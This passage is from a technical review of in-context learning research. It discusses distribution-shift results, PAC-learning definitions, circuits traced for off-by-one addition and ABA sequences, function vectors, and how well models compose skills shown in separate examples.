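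These results are evidence that the models learned from the demonstrations, but they don't show that the models can do without meaningful prompts, because the demonstrations were intact. The inputs were new, the labels were mostly 0 and 1, and nothing in the prompt explained the task, so this is task learning by Pan and colleagues' test. In the substring task, the models also had to work out which of 729 possible six-letter patterns of a, b and c mattered, and they came within three points of the 95% ceiling. Searching for a substring is very common in pretraining data, though, so the models may have had to find only the pattern.

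On reversal, by contrast, the models scored 51% with nonsense instructions, so they had learned almost nothing from up to 100 demonstrations. Even with the rule stated and the steps worked out, they averaged only 61%.

Putting nonsense into the worked steps lowered average accuracy much more, to 23%. Most of this loss came from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Some models still did well on some tasks. For example, GPT-4 Turbo reached 76% on stack operations with 50 demonstrations.

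### How far accuracy falls under shift

De Wynter summarised the effect of the shift by fitting a straight line to the accuracies at the five values of δ. The slope is the average change from one level to the next. For example, accuracies of 50, 48, 47, 46 and 44% give a slope of −1.4. De Wynter doesn't state the unit, but percentage points per level fits the other figures. GPT-4o's slope with chain of thought was −2.7, and a straight line that drops 2.7 points at each level has a standard deviation of 3.8 points, close to the 4 points for GPT-4o's accuracy across the levels.

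| Prompt | Average slope | Total drop from δ = 0 to δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | −1.4 ± 1.9 | 5.6 points |
| Description | −0.5 ± 0.4 | 2.0 points |
| Code | −0.5 ± 0.6 | 2.0 points |
| Optimised | −0.5 ± 0.7 | 2.0 points |
| Plain | −0.4 ± 0.4 | 1.6 points |
| Nonsense instructions | −0.2 ± 0.3 | 0.8 points |

These effects are small. With plain demonstrations, accuracy fell by less than two points on average, even though the strings in some tasks had become several times longer. However, a slope near zero isn't always a sign of robustness, because accuracy can't fall much when a model is already guessing. The vending machine sums had such a slope because the models could hardly do them at any δ.

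The drop for chain of thought is larger, but its spread is larger than the slope. Much of the drop comes from GPT-4o, which lost about 11 points in all, while GPT-4 Turbo lost between two and three.

Some of the drop is probably due to the scoring. De Wynter marked answers in the wrong format as incorrect and limited chain-of-thought outputs to 1,024 tokens. In the worked steps for the substring task, each character takes a line of roughly 20 tokens, so a model that copied this procedure would reach the limit after about 50 characters. The strings average 40 characters at δ = 0 but 179 at δ = 0.85. A model could therefore apply the rule correctly to a long string but be cut off before answering.

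One of de Wynter's controls gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. GPT-4o received random labels in both the demonstrations and the test items, so its readable answers should have been right half the time at every δ. Its chain-of-thought accuracy still fell steadily, with a slope of −1.3, which only unreadable answers can explain. With the real labels and shuffled demonstrations, the slope was −2.9, so unreadable answers could account for about half of that drop, perhaps more. When de Wynter excluded unreadable answers from the scores, average chain-of-thought accuracy rose from 46% to 56%, and its sensitivity to shift became hard to see. This may overcorrect, because the excluded answers probably come from the longest and hardest strings.

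The study is therefore weak evidence that chain of thought is fragile. Experiments that train a model on known reasoning steps can test this more cleanly.

### What counts as learning

De Wynter argues that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense but doesn't fully meet the definition in practice. The definition adapts probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

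In the standard version, which *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) sets out, a learner receives labelled examples from a distribution P and produces a rule h. It has to succeed for every target function in a given class and every distribution P. Success means that, given enough examples,

Pr[error_P(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − γ,

where error_P(h) is the probability that h gives the wrong label to a new item from P. The rule has to be approximately correct, with an error of at most ε, and the learner has to find such a rule with a probability of at least 1 − γ. (The usual letter for γ is δ, which de Wynter uses both for this and for the size of the shift.)

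The learner must cope with whichever distribution P it is given, but the training examples and the new items come from the same P. A learner that sees only short strings can therefore satisfy the definition by doing well on short strings, even if it fails on long ones.

De Wynter instead requires low error on items from any other distribution Q. This is a reasonable requirement, but it is much stronger than that of PAC learning, and de Wynter's list of five differences from the standard definition omits it. Only the results at δ = 0 bear on PAC learning, so a model whose accuracy falls as δ grows has failed de Wynter's test without failing at PAC learning.

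Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) proved in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* that some kinds of function take far longer to learn under shift, even when the learner also sees unlabelled test items and may refuse to answer if these look too different from the training data. One example is monotone functions of d binary inputs, where switching an input on never turns a "yes" into a "no". Ignoring constants and smaller factors, a PAC learner needs roughly 2^√d steps to learn these functions, and a learner under shift needs about 2^d. When d is 100, that is about a thousand steps against about 10³⁰.

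In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) had already given a definition for prompts that is closer to the standard one. The demonstrations and the query are drawn from the same distribution, and the model's error must come within ε of the lowest possible. They prove that a pretrained model can achieve this efficiently if its pretraining data are a mixture of tasks that includes the one in the prompt. Like Xie and colleagues, they find that the demonstrations then do more to identify the task than to teach it.

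Another of de Wynter's changes weakens the definition. Standard PAC learning requires success on a whole class of target functions, so that a learner can't pass by having one answer built in. De Wynter uses a single function instead and argues that it can stand in for the class. But a model that had already learned that function in pretraining would pass without learning anything from the demonstrations, so the definition can't separate task recognition from task learning.

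### Whether the models relied on statistical features

De Wynter concludes that models pick up regularities in the prompt and focus too much on spurious features of the demonstrations, and that this limits their ability to generalise. This may be true, but most of the evidence is also compatible with models inferring rules.

As the number of demonstrations grew, the differences between models and between prompts shrank. One would expect this whether the models were relying on statistical features of the demonstrations or inferring the rule from them.

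De Wynter also points out that accuracy varied widely between tasks of the same formal class. Checking a whole maze path and finding a substring both need only a finite-state automaton, yet the best averages differ by 31 points. But the class describes only the kind of memory a task needs, and tasks in the same class can take different amounts of work. The maze inputs were about ten times as long as the substring inputs at δ = 0, and the model had to read a two-dimensional layout from lines of text. A general method could easily be less reliable on the longer task.

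GPT-4o averaged 48% accuracy when every query came with the same demonstrations and 43% when each query came with a new random set. De Wynter takes this as a sign that the model learns the distribution it observes without generalising to others. But the model carries nothing over from one prompt to the next, so the demonstrations in one prompt can't affect its answer to another. It seems more likely that the fixed set happened to be more helpful than a typical one. This would also explain why accuracy fell much more with plain prompts (from 47% to 29%) than with prompts that described the rule (from 62% to 59%).

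When the prompt described the rule, GPT-4o also did just as well with demonstrations that all had the same label (63% on average) as with demonstrations of both labels (62%). It seems to have followed the stated rule and made little use of the demonstrations, so many of the study's scores are weak evidence for or against learning from examples.

The nearest-neighbours result on Reversal counts slightly against de Wynter's conclusion. If the strings contained an easy statistical clue, the language models didn't find it from the demonstrations alone, though they had far fewer examples than the nearest-neighbours method. De Wynter's shifts can't settle whether the models use the rule or a shortcut, because they make the strings longer or less typical but don't test cases where a specific shortcut and the rule would give different answers.

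### Newer models

No direct replication on newer models seems to have appeared by December 2026. De Wynter expected reasoning models to do better on these tasks but still struggle with complex languages and shifted inputs.

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including reasoning models, on 115 tasks that range from finite-state problems to ones that need a full general-purpose computer. The models did worse on tasks that require a more powerful machine. More computation at answering time consistently helped, with no sign of a hard limit, but reliable performance would have required an extremely large amount of it. The prompts state the rules, so the results show how well models carry out a known procedure, not whether they can discover one.

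Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested learning from examples on 18 fairly small open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They put strings from an artificial grammar in the prompt, with no instructions, and checked whether the model gave higher probability to new grammatical strings than to strings with a single error. They scored this on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With up to 32 examples, the Qwen2.5 models averaged 0.78 and the Llama 3 models 0.59. When the researchers instead trained the models' weights on the examples, all of the models eventually scored above 0.99.

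These differences between models don't fit well with de Wynter's finding that models become alike, although 32 examples may be too few for this to happen. Qwen2.5-7B also learned the same grammar less well from its prompt when the strings consisted of tokens that had rarely appeared in pretraining, much as the Pythia models had trouble copying rare tokens.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested the models on related grammars, made by changing one to five of the original rules. The models did well only on the nearest grammar, whether they had learned from the prompt or from training. This shift differs from de Wynter's because it changes the rule itself, so even a model that had learned the first grammar perfectly would not be expected to prefer strings from a distant one.

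## Two new rules traced inside models: off-by-one addition and ABA sequences

De Wynter's scores don't show whether the models used the rule or a shortcut, because both often give the same answer. Researchers can also investigate this by tracing how a model arrives at its answer, mainly with activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy an internal signal from one run into the same place in the other, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the signal carries information about the difference between the prompts.

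Tracing how a model applies a rule is easiest when the rule is very simple. Researchers have traced this in some detail for addition in which every answer is one too high, and for sequences of arbitrary words in which one word repeats.

### Off-by-one addition

After "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", a model can complete "3+3=" with 6, following ordinary arithmetic, or with 7, following the demonstrations. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested this on six open models from 2023 and 2024. In this example, 7 also continues the sequence 3, 5, but the paper's prompts used random sums, such as 4+3=8 and 3+2=6, with numbers up to 999. The right answer to the query was never the answer to a demonstration, so the model couldn't copy it.

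All six models learned the rule to some extent and did better with more demonstrations. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 14B were nearly perfect with eight. On single-digit sums, Gemma-2 9B scored 33% with four demonstrations and 86% with 16, while Llama-2 7B, the oldest of the six, reached only 6%. Mistral 7B and Qwen-2.5 7B also improved. Qwen and Gemma, which process numbers one digit at a time, did worse on larger numbers. In slides for a 2026 conference talk on the same work, Ye and colleagues give an example in which Llama-3 8B completes "2+2=" with 5 after only one demonstration, "1+1=3".

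The researchers treat off-by-one addition as two steps, f(g(x)), where g is a familiar task and f changes its answer. Flipped labels also fit this description, with f swapping "positive" and "negative". A model can flip labels by looking up each replacement in the prompt, but in off-by-one addition it has to apply f to a sum whose replacement the prompt doesn't show.

### How the extra one reaches the answer

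Ye and colleagues ran Gemma-2 9B on ordinary prompts ("1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=") and off-by-one prompts ("1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3="), and copied the outputs of individual attention heads from the ordinary run into the off-by-one run. To find which heads supply information to which, they used path patching, which lets the copied signal affect only one chosen destination, such as the final answer or the input to another head.

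Let F be the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the ordinary answer is than the off-by-one answer. They measured the effect of a patch as

r = (F_patched − F_off-by-one) / (F_off-by-one − F_ordinary).

An r of 0 means the patch had no effect, and an r of −100% means it fully restored ordinary addition. With 16 demonstrations, F averaged 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on off-by-one prompts, so a patch that raised F from −1.26 to 1.0 would have an r of −27%. Patching a single head in layer 39 produced an r of this size, though with only four demonstrations.

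This procedure picked out 18 of the model's 672 attention heads, in three groups:

| Heads | Layers (of 0 to 41) | Active at | Attend to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 previous-token heads | 29–38 | Each demonstrated answer | The equals sign before it | Record how the answer differs from the expected one |
| 6 function-induction heads | 25–39 | The last equals sign | The demonstrated answers | Bring the "+1" to the query |
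| 4 consolidation heads | 40–41 | The last equals sign | That sign and the start of the text | Weigh 6 against 7 |

On this account, the model does ordinary addition in its earlier layers. At the equals sign in "1+1=", it predicts 2. When the next token turns out to be 3, the previous-token heads compare it with the prediction stored at the equals sign. At "3+3=", the earlier layers compute 6. The function-induction heads then attend to the demonstrated answers, retrieve the recorded difference and apply it to the 6.

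This resembles the way induction heads work, except that the later heads retrieve an operation on numbers instead of a token.

Some details don't fit the account. One function-induction head is in layer 25, below all eight previous-token heads, so it can't get its information from them. When Ye and colleagues added the output of the previous-token heads to a simple copying prompt, this made the next number up more likely, as expected, but it also made the next number down more likely. They also say the role of the consolidation heads is still unclear.

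### Removing the function-induction heads

The evidence for the function-induction heads is stronger. Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of all six heads with their outputs from the ordinary run. Gemma's off-by-one accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and it gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. Setting the six function-induction heads' outputs to zero gave the same result as replacing them, which suggests that the accuracy drop wasn't caused by an instruction to add normally in the replacement outputs. Without these heads, the model can evidently still add but no longer adds the extra 1.

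To see what each head contributes, the researchers added its output to a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. Each head did only part of the operation. Given an input x, one head made x + 1 more likely, another made all digits above x more likely, and others made x or x − 1 less likely. The combined output of nine heads (the original six and three weaker ones) made x + 1 the favoured answer.

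The 18 heads account for most of the effect. When Ye and colleagues disabled all the other attention heads, the model still recovered 78% of the difference between ordinary and off-by-one prompts. But F was positive, at 0.56, which means that the ordinary answer remained slightly more probable. Adding six more heads raised the share recovered to 89%, just enough to make the off-by-one answer more probable.

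The same three groups appear in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. In Llama-2, the combined effect of the function-induction heads was closer to adding two than adding one, which may be why the model did so badly on the task.

### Ciphers, shifted answers and base-8 addition

Ye and colleagues then removed the same six heads from Gemma-2 9B while it did other tasks. In one, every sum was two too high. In another, the answer to a multiple-choice question was the letter after the correct one, so B if the correct answer was A. A third was a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter two places later in the alphabet. In each case, removing the heads lowered accuracy on the altered task and brought back many of the ordinary answers. Accuracy was still 12% on the shifted multiple-choice questions and 36% on the cipher, but both fell to about zero when they also removed the three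 weaker heads.

The same heads can therefore shift letters as well as numbers, so the mechanism isn't specific to addition. But all of these tasks are shifts, and Gemma could manage only some of them. On the cipher, it did well with shifts of one or two places in either direction and with shifts of 3 and 13. Julius Caesar is supposed to have used a shift of 3, and ROT13, a cipher common on the internet, uses a shift of 13. Gemma probably had an advantage on these two because it had seen them in pretraining.

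The heads also affected base-8 addition, but Gemma hadn't learned that rule. In base 8, a column carries at 8 instead of 10, so 25 + 16 is 43, where ordinary addition gives 41. The test used two-digit sums with two-digit answers, all of which can be solved by adding normally and then adding 2 if the last digits total 8 or more. A perfect score would therefore not distinguish base-8 arithmetic from this shortcut.

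Gemma didn't reliably use the shortcut either. Ye and colleagues gave it 100 prompts of each type, with 32 demonstrations in each, and checked which digits it changed from the ordinary answer:

| Last digits total | Example | Change needed | Made the right change | Changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60 + 16 = 76 | None | 93 | 93 |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35: 48 becomes 50 | Both digits | 16 | 68 |
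| 10 or more | 25 + 16: 41 becomes 43 | Last digit only | 14 | 83 |

So Gemma usually gave the ordinary answer and was right when no carry was needed. In 16 of the sums whose last digits totalled 8 or 9, it changed only the first digit, which follows neither base 8 nor the shortcut. Without the six heads, it made no adjustment in any of the 300 sums. These heads therefore produce whatever adjustment the model makes, whether or not it follows the right rule. Ye and colleagues suggest that Gemma can induce "add two" but struggles to induce the condition for adding it.

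### ABA and ABB sequences

In the other task, the demonstrations are groups of three words, and the model has to complete a new group:

| | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | cup, lamp, cup | cup, lamp, lamp |
| Demonstration | tree, fish, tree | tree, fish, fish |
| Query | moon, sock, … | moon, sock, … |
| Answer | moon | sock |

The words are random, so associations between them don't help. An ordinary induction head doesn't help either, since neither "moon" nor "sock" appears earlier in the prompt. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3 70B was right 95% of the time after two demonstrations. They traced the answer to three stages, each with its own set of attention heads.

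In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" act at the third word of each demonstration. In "cup, lamp, cup", they attend from the second "cup" to the first and mark it as a repeat of the first word, in effect labelling it A. In the ABB version, they mark "lamp" as B. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" act at the end of the query. They attend to the third word of each demonstration, pick up the label A each time and predict that A comes next. In the later layers, "retrieval heads" find the query word in the A role and copy it, giving "moon".

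To test this, the researchers needed to separate a word's role from the word itself. They compared pairs of prompts like these (the real ones had two demonstrations):

- cup, lamp, cup; moon, sock, …
- lamp, cup, cup; sock, moon, …

The answer to both is "moon", but the first prompt follows ABA and the second ABB. Patching copies a head's output from the second prompt into the first. The answer should stay the same if the head carries the word "moon", but change to "sock" if it carries the rule, because the model would then apply ABB to "moon, sock". Patching the symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads shifted the answer toward "sock". For the retrieval heads, the test used prompts with the same rule but different query words, and the answer followed the copied word.

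Removing the heads with the largest effects in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. In a control experiment that removed the least important heads in the same layers, the probability reached zero only after almost all of the heads were removed. The researchers also compared the heads' outputs across prompts. In the first two stages, the outputs depended mostly on a word's role but retained some information about its identity. The model therefore seems to use approximate versions of A and B, which may make it somewhat less reliable with some words than with others.

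We may also not need to describe A and B as variables. A head could carry "repeat the first word" or "repeat the second word" and pass all of these tests, because in these groups of three words the first is always A and the second is always B.

### The same circuit with fewer demonstrations

Yang, Campbell and colleagues studied a large model that had nearly mastered the task. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) examined smaller models as they improved with more demonstrations. On ABA sequences, Gemma 2-2B was right 17% of the time with one demonstration, 93% with four and 99% with ten.

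Wessel found all three stages with a single demonstration. As the number of demonstrations grew from one to ten, mostly the same heads remained important, but their effects on the answer became up to eight times as large. This pattern was clearest in Gemma and Llama 3.1-8B. In Qwen 3-4B, the order of the leading heads changed more.

However, this analysis included only prompts that Gemma answered correctly, so it doesn't show what happens in the majority of one-shot prompts, on which Gemma fails. To cover these too, Wessel used activation patching on all the prompts, copying signals from ten-shot runs into runs with one demonstration or none. With one demonstration, copying the outputs of all three groups of heads raised Gemma's ABA accuracy from 17% to 88%. With none, the prompt contained only two words, and Gemma repeated the first one 1% of the time. Copying the outputs of seven symbolic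 induction heads and nine retrieval heads raised this to 56%. When the copied signals came from an ABB prompt instead, Gemma repeated the second word.

Part of this improvement may come from copying the answer. The ten-shot prompt had the same query, and retrieval heads carry the word to be copied. Patching these heads alone raised one-shot accuracy to 67%. Wessel argues that if the patch simply supplied the answer, accuracy should have reached 99%, as it does with ten demonstrations. But a patch that supplied the answer imperfectly could also explain the lower accuracy.

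A better test is to patch only the symbolic induction heads, using a ten-shot prompt with entirely different words. The copied signal then can't contain the answer. These are the results for ABA sequences, in per cent:

| Model and demonstrations | No patch | All stages | Retrieval heads only | Symbolic induction heads only, same words | Symbolic induction heads only, different words | Random heads |
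|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, none | 1.0 | 56.0 | 17.5 | 31.0 | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2-2B, one | 16.5 | 87.5 | 67.0 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, none | 2.5 | 72.0 | 48.0 | 35.5 | 38.5 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, one | 59.5 | 94.5 | 84.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 3-4B, none | 0.0 | 44.0 | 15.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3-4B, one | 27.0 | 95.5 | 86.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 30.0 |

In Llama, the signal for the rule worked about equally well with the same words and with different ones. In Gemma it lost some of its effect with different words, and in Qwen with no demonstrations it hardly worked. The signal is therefore largely independent of the words in Llama, but only partly so in the two smaller models.

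With one demonstration, Gemma's later layers can already apply the rule if they receive a clear enough signal, and extra demonstrations strengthen that signal. Wessel also found growing signals in a letter-sequence task, where the model had to raise the last letter by one or lower the first by one. In this task, Gemma's most important symbolic induction head and retrieval head were the same as for ABA sequences, but the abstraction heads were different.

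### Function vectors

If demonstrations only supply a signal, it should be possible to extract the signal and use it without them. A function vector is an attempt to do this. To make one, a researcher runs the model on many correctly answered prompts for one task and averages each chosen head's output at the last token. The function vector is the sum of these averages:

v = Σ over heads of (average output of the head).

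Averaging over prompts with different words mostly removes information about the individual words and keeps what the prompts have in common. The researcher then adds v to the model's internal state as it reads a query with no demonstrations, and checks whether the model now does the task.

Wessel made one function vector for ABA and another for ABB from 29 attention heads in Gemma 2-2B. Adding the ABA vector in layer 12 raised accuracy on prompts without demonstrations from 1% to 86%. The ABB vector raised it from 11% to 88.5%. Random vectors of the same size brought accuracy to almost zero.

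These results depended on making the vector 25 times larger. ABA accuracy was 2% with the vector at its natural size, 55% at ten times that size, and 21.5% at a hundred times. The experiment shows that the direction of the vector is enough to make the model follow the rule, but not that the model normally relies on such a strong signal.

Next, Wessel disabled some of the heads while adding the vector:

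| | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Vector added | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| Vector added, symbolic induction heads disabled | 65.0% | 89.0% |
| Vector added, retrieval heads disabled | 13.0% | 28.5% |

The vector can therefore do most of what the symbolic induction heads do, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a word. This fits with Yang, Campbell and colleagues' finding that, in their model, a head's importance for symbolic induction correlated at 0.82 with its contribution to function vectors, but at only 0.13 with a standard measure of induction heads. It also helps explain why removing function-vector heads did much more damage than removing induction heads in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments.

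But not every rule uses the same heads. Ye and colleagues compared their function-induction heads in Llama-2 7B with the function-vector heads that earlier researchers had found in the same model using other tasks. The two sets did not overlap, as the function-vector heads were all in layers 9 to 16 and the function-induction heads were in layers 29 to 31. Ye and colleagues suggest that the function-induction heads are a late version of the same mechanism, active when a task has a second step.

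### Heads for task recognition and task learning

Yang, Cho and Inoue, who scored attention heads for task recognition and task learning in ordinary classification, use "task recognition" in a narrow sense, for recognising the set of labels. Let a be a head's output, and let each label have a direction u in the model's internal space. Their scores are

recognition = ‖Pa‖ and learning = (average of a · (u_correct − u_other)) / ‖Pa‖,

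where Pa is the part of a that lies in the space spanned by the label directions, ‖Pa‖ is its length, and the average is over the incorrect labels.

In the main experiments, they removed the top 3% of heads of each kind from Llama-3-8B and averaged the results over seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, this share fell by only about 10% but accuracy fell by about 30%, so the model still usually chose a valid label but picked the wrong one more often.

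They also scrambled the letters in the demonstration texts, which left the labels intact but made it impossible to learn what kind of text each label went with. Removing the learning heads then made almost no difference, as expected if those heads match texts to labels.

The separation between the two kinds of head is partly a product of the scores. Take a task with two labels whose directions are at right angles and have length 1, and compare two heads:

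| Effect on the correct label | Effect on the other label | Correct label's lead | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +3 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Both heads favour the correct label by the same amount, but the second gets a learning score seven times as high because the formula divides by the recognition score. A head that did both jobs would look mainly like a recognition head, so the small overlap between the two lists is weaker evidence that the jobs are separate than the different effects of removing the heads.

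The recognition heads may also be specific to certain labels. When Yang, Cho and Inoue replaced the usual labels with arbitrary ones, removing the heads they had identified using the original labels had little effect. The model presumably used other heads to recognise the new labels.

They also made vectors from each kind of head and added them to prompts without demonstrations. On classification tasks, vectors from recognition heads raised accuracy to about the level reached with demonstrations, while vectors from learning heads helped less. Vectors from learning heads helped more when the task was to write a positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of labels. So a function vector that works on a classification task may do little more than steer the model toward the task's labels. The ABA and ABB vectors must do more, because they lead to different answers from the same two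 words.

### Where the machinery comes from

The heads in all of these experiments formed during training, before the model saw any test prompts. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, investigated what kind of training produces them. They trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences with one demonstration each. The models developed symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama, but applied the rule to the query without the other two groups of heads.

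To check whether a model represented the rule separately from the words, Li and Webb replaced the average internal signal for one rule with the average signal for the other. The "flip rate" is how often this made the model give the answer that the other rule requires. It depended heavily on how varied the training data were:

| What varied in training | Flip rate with little variety | Flip rate with more variety |
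|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | Near 0% (200 examples) | 100% (100,000 or more) |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% (50 words) | Close to 100% (500 or more) |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |
| Share of words that always play the same role | Near 0% (all words) | 98% (no words) |

With 200 examples, the model failed to learn the task. The models trained on words with fixed roles all did well on new sequences of the same kind. But if some words appear only as A and others only as B, a model can succeed by remembering each word's role. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, models trained this way with a vocabulary of 100 words failed. Models with larger vocabularies passed the reversed test, even when every word had played a fixed role in training.

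Li and Webb measured most of these flip rates when a model first reached 95% accuracy. If training continued, the rate for small vocabularies eventually rose sharply, so limited variety can delay the abstract solution without preventing it. A network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, which suggests that the training data matter more than the design of the transformer.

Variety doesn't always have this effect. Ye and colleagues trained a small transformer on an equal mix of ordinary addition and sums that were two too high, with five demonstrations per prompt. The model then scored 76% on off-by-one addition, which was not in its training data, but only 16% on ordinary addition and 11% on the sums that were two too high. It apparently gave the answer halfway between those of the two training rules, whichever one the prompt followed, rather than generalising to a new rule.

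### Learned or retrieved

The demonstrations determine whether a large model answers 6 or 7, or "moon" or "sock", and the rule carries over to sums and words that weren't in the demonstrations. In these two tasks, the models therefore compute something more abstract than a copied token, and to that extent they learn the rule from the prompt. But the weights already contain the operations, such as adding one or repeating the first word of a group, and the demonstrations mainly select one of them. This is especially clear in Li and Webb's small models, which were trained on both rules and only had to identify which one the prompt followed.

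Off-by-one addition is the better candidate for a new rule, since it combines two familiar operations in an unusual way. On the Bayesian account, its prior probability was low but not zero. The failure on base-8 sums suggests that combining familiar operations stops working when the rule is only slightly more complex, at least in Gemma-2 9B without a chain of thought.

ABA and ABB are simpler still. The answer is always one of the two words in the query, so the model only has to choose between the first and the last. Niu and colleagues' task with lists of four words is essentially a longer version of this, and Llama 3.1 8B did far worse on the two middle words than on the first and last. Their lists used random tokens, some rare, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Wessel's. But they suggest that the circuit for ABA sequences may succeed partly because a list of two words has no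 middle words.

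## Combining two skills shown in separate examples

A model that has learned a rule should be able to use it as part of a larger one. Someone who can give the opposite of a word and can swap two words doesn't need further examples to do both at once. A model that answers by finding a similar demonstration may struggle, because no demonstration closely resembles the combined query. Researchers test this with composite tasks, which combine two or more simpler tasks, done together or in sequence. The demonstrations in these tests mainly show each skill separately, whereas those for off-by-one addition, also a composite task, show the combined operation.

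Suppose that * before two words means "give the opposites" and # after them means "swap":

| | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of opposites | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand |
| Demonstration of swapping | Sad Less # | Less Sad |
| Query | * Rich Humble # | Proud Poor |

The opposites of "Rich Humble" are "Poor Proud", and swapping them gives "Proud Poor". Swapping first gives the same answer. A language model has already learned about opposites in pretraining, so it only has to learn what the two symbols mean and that both apply to the query.

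### Skills that act on separate parts of the input

In *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, Xu, Shi and Liang (2024) built a set of composite tasks of this kind and used them to test open models from the Llama, Mistral and GPT families. Each prompt had ten demonstrations, which showed either only the separate skills or the composite task itself.

Some of the tasks combine skills "by parts". If the skills are capitalising words and adding one to numbers, the answer to "684 cat" is "685 CAT", and each skill acts on its own part of the input. Others combine skills "by steps", so that both act on the same words. If * means "capitalise" and parentheses mean "swap", the answer to "( * bell * ford )" is "FORD BELL". These are the results for Llama 2, in per cent:

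| Composite task | Kind | Skills shown separately (7B / 13B / 70B) | Composite shown (7B / 13B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise, add one | Parts | 74 / 69 / 97 | 99 / 100 / 100 |
| Capitalise, swap | Steps | 7 / 1 / 37 | 96 / 98 / 100 |
| Capitalise, add two numbers | Steps | 3 / 23 / 44 | 52 / 77 / 100 |
| Swap, past tense | Steps | 0 / 1 / 62 | 86 / 95 / 98 |
| Swap, opposites | Steps | 0 / 0 / 0 | 12 / 37 / 37 |
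| Remainder, add two numbers and one | Steps | 0 / 1 / 1 | 13 / 13 / 12 |

The 70B model was right 100% of the time on capitalising and on swapping, but only 37% of the time when it had to combine the two after seeing them in separate examples. It scored 100% when the examples showed the combined task, so it could clearly produce the combined answers. But a model given such examples can treat the combination as a single new task, so that score isn't evidence that it can compose skills.

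The last two rows are harder to interpret because the 70B model was weak on some of the separate skills. It was right on only 65% of opposites and 43% of remainders.

Xu and colleagues concluded that larger models do better on tasks by parts but generally not on tasks by steps. Their figures are more mixed. Llama 2 70B did much better than the 13B model on three of the five tasks by steps. On capitalising and swapping, Llama 3 scored 52% with 8 billion parameters and 72% with 70 billion. Llama 1's scores rise and fall as the models get larger. On swapping and past tense, for example, the 7B model scored 57% and the 65B model 5%. These results look more like unreliability than a limit that size can't overcome.

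The notation may also explain part of the difference. In "684 cat", the number and the word are easy to tell apart, and there are no operators. In "( * bell * ford )", the model has to interpret two unfamiliar symbols, one inside the other. GPT-4 and Claude 3 also failed an example that required capitalising and swapping. Written instructions seemed to help ChatGPT and Claude 3, though Xu and colleagues didn't measure by how much.

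### A theory of separate parts

To explain the difference, Xu and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer with a single linear attention layer. Its input x is a list of numbers, and the answer to simple task k is

y_k = w_k · x,

where w_k is a list of coefficients. The tasks have "confined support" if each depends on its own entries of x, and its demonstrations are close to zero in all the others. For instance, one task might use only the first ten entries and another only the next ten. The demonstrations of one task then hardly interfere with what the model learns about the other.

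A composite query asks for the signs of both answers. Let A be the share of these signs that the model gets right. If the tasks have confined support and their entries are almost uncorrelated, then with high probability

A(demonstrations of both tasks) ≥ A(first task's only) + A(second task's only).

This plausibly explains why "684 cat" is easy, but it does little to explain why "( * bell * ford )" is hard. In the simplified model, the two answers are separate numbers and neither task acts on the other's output, so it has no equivalent of swapping words that the language model has already changed. For tasks that share entries, Xu and colleagues prove only that in at least one case, demonstrations of both tasks help no more than demonstrations of one.

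### More demonstrations of the skills, lower accuracy

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found that more demonstrations of each skill made models worse at combining the two, even though they should help a model that is unsure what * and # mean. They tested nine composite tasks from the earlier suite on 12 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Ten were Llama and Mistral models, and the other two were smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

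Each prompt had k demonstrations of each skill and k_c of the composite task, in random order. Increasing k_c raised accuracy, but increasing k usually lowered it. Llama-13B's accuracy fell by 7.5 points on average as k rose from 2 to 30.

Extra demonstrations of the individual skills did less harm when a model had nearly mastered a task. Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B did well on many of the tasks once the prompt had several composite demonstrations, and adding skill demonstrations then made little difference. On a harder task, which combined opposites and swapping, the added skill demonstrations still lowered accuracy substantially. Extra composite demonstrations also lowered accuracy on queries that needed only one skill.

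### Why the extra demonstrations do harm

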